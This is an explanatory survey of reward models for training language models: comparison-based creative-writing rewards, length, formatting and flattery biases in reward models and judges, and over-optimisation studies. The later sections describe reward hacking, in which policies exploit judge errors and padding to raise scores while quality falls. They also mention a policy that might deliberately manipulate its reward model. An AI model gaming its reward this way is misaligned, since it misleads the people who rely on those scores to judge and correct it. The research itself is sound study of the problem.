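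On 500 new pairs, the largest version of the reward model agreed with expert screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A standard Bradley–Terry model of the same size reached 54.1%, barely above chance. Fein and colleagues had reached 78% with the same kind of model on readers' votes for complete stories, so part of its gap with the reward model here may come from poor training.

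To train the policy, Li and colleagues reused Writing-Zero's random reference but changed the weight of each win or loss. The weight depends on how uncertain the model was while writing, measured by the entropy of its word choices. A win counts half if the model was confident and 1.5 times if it was unsure. A loss counts normally if the model was unsure and 1.5 times if it was confident. This gives the policy less reward for repeating successes that already come easily.

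Human annotators compared the stories for 300 new prompts:

| RLCS compared with | RLCS better | Tie | RLCS worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Training on the Bradley–Terry reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

In the middle row, the reward model and the weighting of wins and losses both differ, so the team also trained a version with the same weighting but the Bradley–Terry reward model. RLCS won 62.7% of comparisons against it. Training with a reward model that agrees with experts 14 points more often therefore does seem to produce better stories. It is less certain that the reward model must write out an analysis to reach that agreement, because the baseline is weak. The evidence also covers only continuing a story from a detailed plan, which leaves the policy much less to invent than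 an open prompt would.

### Adding one criterion at a time

RLCS needed thousands of expert choices and much stronger models as teachers. Motwani and colleagues tested whether a small model could improve using only its own judgement. Their policy, Qwen3-4B, writes eight drafts for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the same model compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A draft's reward on a criterion is the share of the other seven drafts that it beats.

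Training starts with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps. The full list of 13 moves on to plot and character and ends with originality. The newest criterion carries half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. By the end, originality counts for 50% and each of the other twelve for about 4%.

The interval of 100 steps comes from an experiment on over-optimisation. The team trained several models, each on a single criterion, and tracked their overall quality. Performance on the criterion kept improving, but overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell. Changing the criterion at that point is meant to keep the early gain in overall quality and avoid the later decline.

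GPT-5.2 compared the stories of the trained models with those of the starting model on FictionBench, a set of story prompts. The win rates separate the effect of comparison from the effect of the changing rubric:

| Reward | All criteria from the start | Criteria added one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Marks | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Comparisons | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Switching from marks to comparisons gained 12 points with the full rubric and 18 when criteria were added gradually. Adding criteria gradually gained only 4 points with comparisons and lost 2 with marks. Each FictionBench evaluation uses 40 pairs of stories, judged seven times each, so differences of a few points are not reliable. Three runs with the criteria in random order scored 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, which suggests the carefully chosen order did not matter.

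On HealthBench, gradual criteria helped much more. They raised the gain over the starting model from 8.3% to 13.4% when the judge gave marks, and switching to comparisons raised it only to 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues explain that a judge can mark a medical criterion, such as whether the response lists a treatment's side effects, fairly reliably without seeing a second response. This fits the general argument that comparison should help most when a judge has no firm standard for giving marks.

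With gradual criteria, the average win rate on FictionBench over five runs was still rising after 1,000 steps and reached about 75% by step 1,300, whereas with a fixed rubric it levelled off between 55% and 65%. The fixed-rubric model also repeated phrases more than the starting model did, while the model with gradual criteria repeated them less. One of the fixed-rubric stories has a string of stray symbols in the middle of its first sentence, which evidently did little to lower the judge's score.

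The team trained without a KL penalty. Adding one at the strength they tried lowered the win rate to 50.5%, which means it prevented almost all improvement. With this method, the policy apparently has to move far from the starting model to write better, so protection against reward hacking has to come from the comparisons and the changing criteria.

Three professional annotators also compared the trained model's stories with the starting model's, making 500 comparisons each in random order. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time and were unanimous on 70.8% of comparisons. If each had chosen independently at that rate, they would have been unanimous only about 38% of the time, so they were responding to differences they could all see. This is strong evidence that a 4-billion-parameter model can learn to write better stories from its own comparisons. But the annotators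 did not compare the method with its rivals, so the claim that it beats a fixed rubric depends on language models as judges.

Comparing every pair is expensive. Eight drafts make 28 pairs, and once all 13 criteria are active, each prompt requires at least 364 verdicts.

### A fixed set of opponents

If drafts are compared only with one another, the model's reward can stay the same while its writing improves or declines. *Tournament Style RL*, another method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, instead compares each draft with a small, fixed set of reference answers of varying quality. The researchers collect and rank these answers before training. A draft's score is the share of them that it beats.

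With ten references, a draft that beats six gets 0.6. One mistaken verdict changes that score by 0.1, but with a single random reference it would turn +1 into −1. The average score can also show progress, because a rise from 0.3 to 0.6 means the judge now prefers the policy's drafts to a larger share of the same references.

Jia and colleagues considered a similar approach, reusing a good response from an earlier round as the reference, but rejected it because the policy soon surpasses such a reference. A range of references delays this problem, but once every draft beats all ten, every score is 1 and the policy learns nothing more. The policy can also learn to produce features that the judge rewards and the references lack. Some of the references therefore need to be better than anything the policy can yet write.

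According to its published summary, *Tournament Style RL* clearly outperformed existing approaches on four subjective tasks with two models, and people also preferred its outputs in blind comparisons. The summary doesn't include the number of people or how often they preferred those outputs, so it's hard to tell how large the improvement was.

### When part of the request can be checked

Creative requests often include requirements that can be checked, such as a word limit or a compulsory opening sentence. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an advertising slogan that must start with "X" and have at most 15 words. One slogan follows both rules and scores 8.9 for writing, while another breaks them and scores 9.0. A reward for writing quality alone favours the second slogan, even though the customer can't use it.

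Their method, developed at the Chinese company Tencent, gives absolute scores and doesn't compare drafts directly. The writing score comes from a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on 200,000 human choices. A separate language model turns the request into a checklist, and a draft passes only if it meets every item. (Leaving even word limits to a language model has its own risk, since it may miscount.)

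The simplest way to combine the two is to average them with fixed weights. But if seven of eight drafts fail the check, the group's average is so low that a well-written failure can still end up above it and become more probable. RLMR instead calculates a new penalty for each group, large enough to put every failed draft below the average. Let $n$ be the number of drafts, $k$ the number that fail, $r_{\max}$ the highest writing score among the failures, and $\gamma$ the distance below the average that the best of them must have. The penalty $\delta$ must satisfy

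$$\delta \ge \frac{n\,(r_{\max} + \gamma) - \sum_i r_i}{n - k}$$

With a third slogan that follows the rules and scores 7.1, the three scores add up to 25. If $\gamma$ is 1, the penalty is (3 × 10 − 25)/2, or 2.5. This lowers the score of the slogan that breaks the rules from 9.0 to 6.5, and the average becomes 7.5. Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantages are 1.4 for the better slogan that follows the rules, −0.4 for the weaker one and −1 for the one that breaks them.

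The penalty depends on the group's results. If seven slogans score 9 but fail the rule, and the only one that passes scores 3, the penalty rises to 14 and the poor slogan gets the only positive advantage. The policy then learns to follow the rule first, even when that makes the writing much worse. If no draft passes, the method discards the whole group.

Liao and colleagues tested this on several models. The results for Qwen2.5-32B show what each part of the reward contributes:

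| Training | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

The first two benchmarks, WritingBench and WriteEval, measure writing, and the last two measure how well a model follows instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the responses on WritingBench. On WriteEval, Claude Opus 4 compared each response with a reference answer, which experts had chosen as the best of the answers from six strong models. Training only on the writing score made the model worse at following instructions, and training only on the instruction check made its writing worse. RLMR improved the scores on all four benchmarks.

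People also evaluated 200 responses. They preferred RLMR to training on the writing score alone in 45.5% of comparisons, and to the fixed average in 33.5%. The rest were ties or losses. The paper's abstract reports a win rate of 72.75%, which matches the 45.5% only if every other comparison was a tie and each tie counted as half a win. The human results are therefore much less impressive than the abstract suggests, particularly for the adaptive penalty, which distinguishes RLMR from the fixed average.

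The model trained only on the writing score earned the highest writing rewards of any version during training. Its responses also grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, and Liao and colleagues blame this growth for the model's failure to follow word limits and other instructions.

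## Why do reward models favour long and heavily formatted answers?

Answers often get longer during training, as those of Tencent's writing model did, because a small preference for length grows at each stage. When people compare two answers, they choose the longer one slightly more often. A reward model trained on these choices learns to associate length with being chosen, since length is easier to detect than quality. The policy then writes longer answers to every prompt, including those where readers would have preferred a short one.

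### How a small preference grows

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied this process in three datasets of paired answers. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions from the Stack Exchange forums, ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one with a prompt designed to make it worse, so the preferences are synthetic. For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and used it to train a small Llama model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO.

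| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer won in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Labelers preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of WebGPT comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model given only which answer was longer would therefore score that answer only ln(55.7/44.3), or about 0.23, higher. The trained reward model relied on length much more heavily. When it scored eight answers to the same prompt, the scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length.

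Singhal and colleagues tracked how much higher the reward model scored the preferred answer than the rejected one in each training pair, over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, so the model had learned little from them. When it scored the preferred answer much higher, that answer was usually the longer one. When it confidently favoured the rejected answer, that answer was usually longer too. The model seems to have learned to favour length from a minority of easy pairs.

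The researchers then estimated how much of the policy's higher reward came from length. They sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, which gives the 2% within-band share in the table. This estimate is shaky because few answers had similar lengths before and after training. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together, the within-band share was 15%. The share may be higher on Stack partly because its answers were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

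Balancing the data, so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, had mixed results. On Stack, the correlation with length disappeared. The new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the starting model's, and judges preferred them to the original policy's answers 57% of the time. But on WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, and on RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62.

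### A reward for length alone

In their best-known experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $L$ is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens gets the full reward of 1, and one of 100 tokens gets 0.64. The researchers compared the resulting policy with the supervised model it started from, using language models to simulate human judges. The table shows how often these judges preferred each method's answers to the starting model's, with average length in tokens in brackets:

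| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

In these comparisons, a reward based only on length produced almost all the improvement that the learned reward did. This doesn't mean that the judges simply preferred longer answers. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length wrote only 18 more tokens than the starting model and won 56% of comparisons, while choosing the longest of eight answers produced longer text but won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and other padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with more description. The experiment is therefore better evidence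 about the reward models, which added little beyond what a word count could provide, than about what makes an answer good.

The researchers acknowledge that the simulated judges may also have favoured length, and no humans checked the result. The findings come from small models and reward models from 2023. Leading reward models in 2026 no longer favour length in this way, and some favour short answers.

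### Length without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of answers without first building a reward model. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. This amounts to training an implicit reward,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. DPO doesn't sample new answers during training, so one might expect it to stay close to the lengths in the data.

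In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained language models on two sets of preference data in which preferred answers were, on average, only slightly longer than rejected ones. In dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Models trained on either set wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

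The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the training data, but length explained between 30% and 46% of its variation on the policy's own answers. A developer who checked for length bias only on the training data would have missed it. The formula for the implicit reward may partly explain the second result. It adds up a log ratio for every token, and these ratios average above zero on text that the policy writes, so longer answers tend to accumulate more reward.

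Answers also lengthened early in training, almost doubling within the first tenth of a pass through the data in one run on the dialogues. The policy's win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at that point. Park and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that attributes part of each preference to length, so the policy learns less from pairs in which the longer answer won. With this term, the policy improved throughout training, and its final answers were about half as long as the original policy's and won more often. The quick gain from length had apparently prevented the original policy from learning harder features.

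### When is a preference for length a bias?

A longer answer can deserve a higher score. If an answer tells a cook only that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, adding that eggs therefore need more time makes it longer and better. Writing out the steps of a calculation also makes an answer longer and more likely to be right. So a correlation between reward and length doesn't prove that a reward model is biased. To show bias, a study must compare answers that are equally good but differ in length.

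Some evidence suggests that evaluators overvalue length even when content suffers. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. These evaluators sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

A study that has only existing answers and verdicts can estimate the effect of length statistically. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against those of a baseline model. The baseline is also GPT-4 Turbo, so its ordinary answers score 50% by definition. Its score rose to 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when it was asked to be concise but still include all the necessary information.

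They then fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts. For each instruction $x$, it predicts the probability that the model beats the baseline as

$$P(\text{win}) = \mathrm{logistic}\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function turns the sum into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Here $\theta$ is the model's overall advantage over the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra paragraph has less effect than the one before.

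Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline on some instruction, so that the first and last terms are zero, and $\phi$ is 0.8. The model would win 65% of the time with an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and 68% of the time with an answer two standard deviations longer. The length-controlled score is the regression's prediction when $\Delta$ is zero, which in this case is 50%.

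With this correction, the same changes in instructions moved the baseline model's score only within a range of 41.9% to 51.6%. Rankings changed considerably. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places as its win rate increased from 15.8% to 30.2%, while a model based on Mistral, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell eight places.

The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena voters also favour longer answers, so the closer match suggests that the judge favoured length more than people did. However, the comparison covers only 38 models, and the improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

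A score corrected for length can still be gamed. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers and cut almost all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the shortened answers' losses to length, so the win rate rose from 3.7% before the correction to 25.9% after it. Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

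### Style on the public leaderboard

In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS applied a similar correction to human votes from its site Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The regression includes the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. These differences are relative, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a much larger gap than 500 against 520.

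Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. The length coefficient implies that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, by this relative measure, would win about 56% of votes if the models were otherwise equal. When the regression left out length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists may therefore be a preference for length, or for whatever else longer answers contain.

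The correction moved some models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

These adjusted ranks are estimates and could be too low for models that write long answers for good reasons. If better models explain more, the regression may count some of their quality as an effect of length. LMSYS acknowledges this and proposes randomised trials to settle it. The four features also leave out other reasons for voting. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributes some of GPT-4o-mini's success to its use of lists and line breaks, but notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet also lost votes by refusing too many requests.

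Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the regression to emojis and emotional tone. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral style, rose. In Arena's published results, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, possibly because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

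### Changing one feature at a time

Editing an answer gives stronger evidence than adjusting votes afterwards, because the two versions have nearly the same content. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected answers with a particular feature, such as bold type, and removed it to make a second version. They made 200 pairs for each feature. A scorer that ignored formatting would choose the original about half the time. Three of the seven scorers they tested show how much the results varied:

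| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | FsfairX reward model | ArmoRM reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 89.5% | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| List | 75.8% | 68.5% | 50.5% |
| Emoji | 86.8% | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 80.5% | 28.5% | 34.5% |
| Link | 87.3% | 64.5% | 27.0% |
| Affirmative tone | 88.8% | 59.5% | 28.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured every feature. FsfairX, a Bradley–Terry model, strongly favoured bold type but usually rejected emojis. ArmoRM scores several qualities of an answer separately and then combines the scores. Zhang and colleagues credit this method for the model's more moderate results, although ArmoRM had the strongest preference of the three for bold type. Some of these preferences may be reasonable, since a useful link adds information.

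The researchers also showed that a small amount of data can create such a bias. They removed every answer with bold type or lists from a training set and trained a reward model on the rest. Given two versions of an answer, the model chose the one with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the version with a list always won. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, or at most about 100 pairs, the rate rose to 71.5%. At 0.7% of the data, the rate was 77.5%. A formatting cue is easy to learn because it looks the same in every answer, and in the added pairs it always predicted the winner.

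When Zhang and colleagues trained policies on their reward models, the policies used more bold type and lists, even when the reward model had been trained on the cleaned data. The increase was larger when the policy generated new answers for scoring throughout training, as in PPO, than when DPO used a fixed set, since new answers give the policy more chances to find what the reward model favours.

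The edited pairs don't show whether readers share these preferences, so Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) also collected human votes in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, then rewrite each result to remove the added feature. They compared the two rewritten versions so that a difference in score would not come merely from one version having been rewritten. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote decided. Four reward models and three language models used as judges scored the answers.

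Reward models' preference for lists is not clearly a bias, because people share it. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, people did so about as often, and the two disagreed on only about one pair in seven. A reward model that learns to prefer lists may therefore accurately predict what people choose when they read two short answers side by side. But this doesn't make lists suitable for an essay, and the questions in this part of the test were single sentences.

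The evidence was much clearer for jargon and vagueness. On these pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance. In one example of added jargon, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" becomes a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". On research questions that needed specific answers, the reward models tended to favour vague ones that touched on many points.

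The results for flattery show why average preferences can mislead. People chose the flattering version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, but their choices differed on about 40% of individual pairs. The language models used as judges chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of these preferences to a dataset used to train all four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. People may have chosen technical answers because they were more accurate, but a reward model trained on the pairs can learn to reward technical vocabulary instead of accuracy.

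### How biased are current reward models?

A correct mathematics solution stays correct when someone pads it, so researchers can vary its length while keeping one part of quality fixed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used this in *One Bias After Another* to test five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each school mathematics problem, they had three solutions: a concise correct one (about 171 words on average), a padded correct one (about 477) and an incorrect one (about 184). They checked whether each model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one as often when the correct solution was padded as when it was concise.

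Length affected the choices of all five reward models. The oldest, from 2023, performed at chance when the solutions had similar lengths but strongly favoured the correct solution once it was padded, so it was rewarding length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and chose the correct solution less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

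Penalizing padding is partly desirable in writing, since few readers want an explanation nearly three times as long as it needs to be. The penalty becomes a fault when a reward model scores a short wrong answer above a long correct one, which is what this test measures. The test can't show how the same models treat a long story or essay, where the extra length may be deliberate and there is no answer key to hold quality constant.

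Length also has a weaker link with reward than it did in 2023. The researchers generated 64 answers to each of a set of general prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length had an average absolute value of 0.10 across the five models. Singhal and colleagues had found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72, though with different prompts and policies. On RewardBench 2, the leading model's scores still had a correlation of 0.27 with length, even though the model penalised padding in the mathematics test. Longer answers on that benchmark may be better on average, so removing the whole correlation could worsen the model's bias against length.

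Fein, Lamparth and colleagues therefore tried a narrower correction. A reward model converts an answer into a long list of internal numbers, then calculates a score from them. The researchers averaged these numbers for padded solutions and subtracted the average for concise ones, which gave them a direction that represents padding. Removing that direction before the model calculated the score greatly reduced the differences in score between padded and concise solutions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

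The same method reduced a bias against expressions of doubt. Without it, putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The method did not work for the bias towards agreeing with the user. On questions where the five models had ranked the right answer first, they preferred a wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time when the prompt suggested it. Correcting this also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or had other drawbacks.

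## What happens when training against a score goes on too long?

Correcting a reward model's bias towards padding doesn't remove the biases that nobody has noticed, and a policy trained for long enough tends to exploit some of them. The policy's score then keeps rising while the quality of its writing levels off or falls. Training past that point is called over-optimisation.

Stiennon and colleagues saw this happen with summaries, but they needed people to judge every policy they trained. Later researchers have mostly tracked quality throughout training with stronger language models instead of people.

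### A larger model in place of the reader

Gao and colleagues simulated the problem. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the reader and treated its score, called the gold score, as true quality. They used this score to choose the better response in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those choices. Each small model served as a proxy, and the researchers optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against its score, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling.

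With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting model. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the two. The gold score, set to zero at the start, closely followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The $\alpha$ term describes the early gain in gold score. The proxy score rises faster, and Gao and colleagues interpret the difference as regressional Goodhart, the part of the proxy's gain that comes from selecting outputs that scored well by chance. The $\beta$ term describes how quickly the gains in gold score shrink and turn into losses, mostly through extremal Goodhart.

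The formula is easy to work through for best-of-$n$ sampling, where the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.2. The gold score peaks at 0.45 when $d = \alpha/2\beta = 1.5$, which means picking the best of about 25 responses. At $d = 3$, or about 22,000 responses, the gold score is back to zero. The chosen response is then no better on average than a random one, even though its proxy score has kept rising. If a better reward model halves $\beta$, the peak moves to about 22,000 responses and doubles to 0.9.

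The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, then used it to predict what would happen with up to 60,000. The prediction held, which is better evidence than a close fit to data they had already seen. They also printed the winning answers to a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", for one of the smaller proxies:

| Responses to choose from | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
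|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer, "a sponge", wins among ten responses but loses to "a tornado" when there are more. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions, because a single question is too noisy. The last row also shows a weakness of the method, since the gold model scores "a pothole" above "a sponge". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model and leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want.

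### What moves the peak

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons helped, but going through the same ones four times did not.

The larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but it didn't over-optimise more. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence. The researchers tested only these two sizes, and warn that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might not follow this pattern.

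The KL penalty did little more than stop training early, since policies trained with and without it had about the same gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing how strongly different methods optimize, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling to achieve the same improvement.

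They also calculated what collecting fresh comparisons could achieve. Suppose developers cover the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model before each one. Every stage then adds $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta \log(d/k))$, and the $k$ stages together give

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The gain over a single long run is $\beta d \log k$. Retraining should therefore recover some of the losses that $\beta$ describes, but none of the losses caused by noise. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same at every stage, which the researchers didn't test.

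*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the set-up with newer models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Performance grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence that training allows. Whichever is smaller sets the limit. Once $K$ is large enough, moving further from the starting model gains nothing without more comparisons, and these help slowly. If a developer has 10,000 comparisons and wants 10% better performance, $\log M$ must rise by 21%, which takes about 70,000 comparisons.

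### A judge that gives too much credit

A judge using a rubric answers narrower questions than "which response is better?", so rubrics might be harder to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own weighted rubric. One judge provided the reward. Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but their grades didn't affect the training.

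The weak training judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used for their rubric rewards. Before training, it agreed with the majority of the three reference models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. In most of its mistakes, it gave credit where the reference models gave none. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects, but costs much more to run.

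Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They define the exploitation rate as the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three reference models reject. Suppose the judge newly credits the cook's answer for defining its terms (2 points) and for making no unsupported claim (4 points). If all three reference models reject only the second verdict, the rate is 4/6, or 67%.

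With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the credit the policy had newly gained was credit that no reference model would give. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These rates are probably underestimates, because a case isn't counted if even one reference model would also give the credit.

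Some of the increase could simply mean that real improvements were running out, which would leave mistakes as a larger share of the new credit. The scores in medicine show what happened to the answers themselves:

| Training step | Reference models' rubric score, weak judge | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 33.2% | 25.5% | 26.6% |
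| 200 | 36.5% | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 36.9% | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 450 | 36.0% | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The weak judge's score kept rising until training ended, while the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. The paper puts the loss at a quarter, but its printed scores give 19%. By these measures, the final model is still much better than the original. A developer who trusted the weak judge would have trained more than twice as long as was useful and ended with a slightly worse model than the one from step 200.

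Using a larger policy did not prevent the problem. Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters received higher scores from the reference models, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. This fits the earlier finding that policy size hardly affected over-optimisation.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to detect the peak without running three strong judges. At each check, the policy writes answers given the rubric. The researchers then measure the difference in those answers' average log-probability per token with and without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the highest score from the reference models. But the gap can only show whether the policy is still learning to satisfy the rubric, not whether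 the rubric describes a good answer.

### Three kinds of judging error

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and all three reference models refused it. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main groups. Those descriptions deliberately omit the subject matter, so the table illustrates the errors with the cook's runny eggs:

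| Judging error | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | Says that water boils at a lower temperature at altitude and that eggs need longer | Mentions only the lower temperature |
| Treating something unstated as if the answer had said it | 34.6% | Says that turning up the heat won't help | Says only that air pressure sets the boiling point |
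| Accepting the right topic in place of the exact claim | 29.4% | Says that water boils at about 93 °C at 80 kilopascals | Says that altitude affects cooking |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, and those proportions barely changed during training. The policy apparently produced more and more answers that were prone to ordinary grading errors, rather than finding a single trick. An answer that touches briefly on many subjects gives a judge many chances to make all three types of error.

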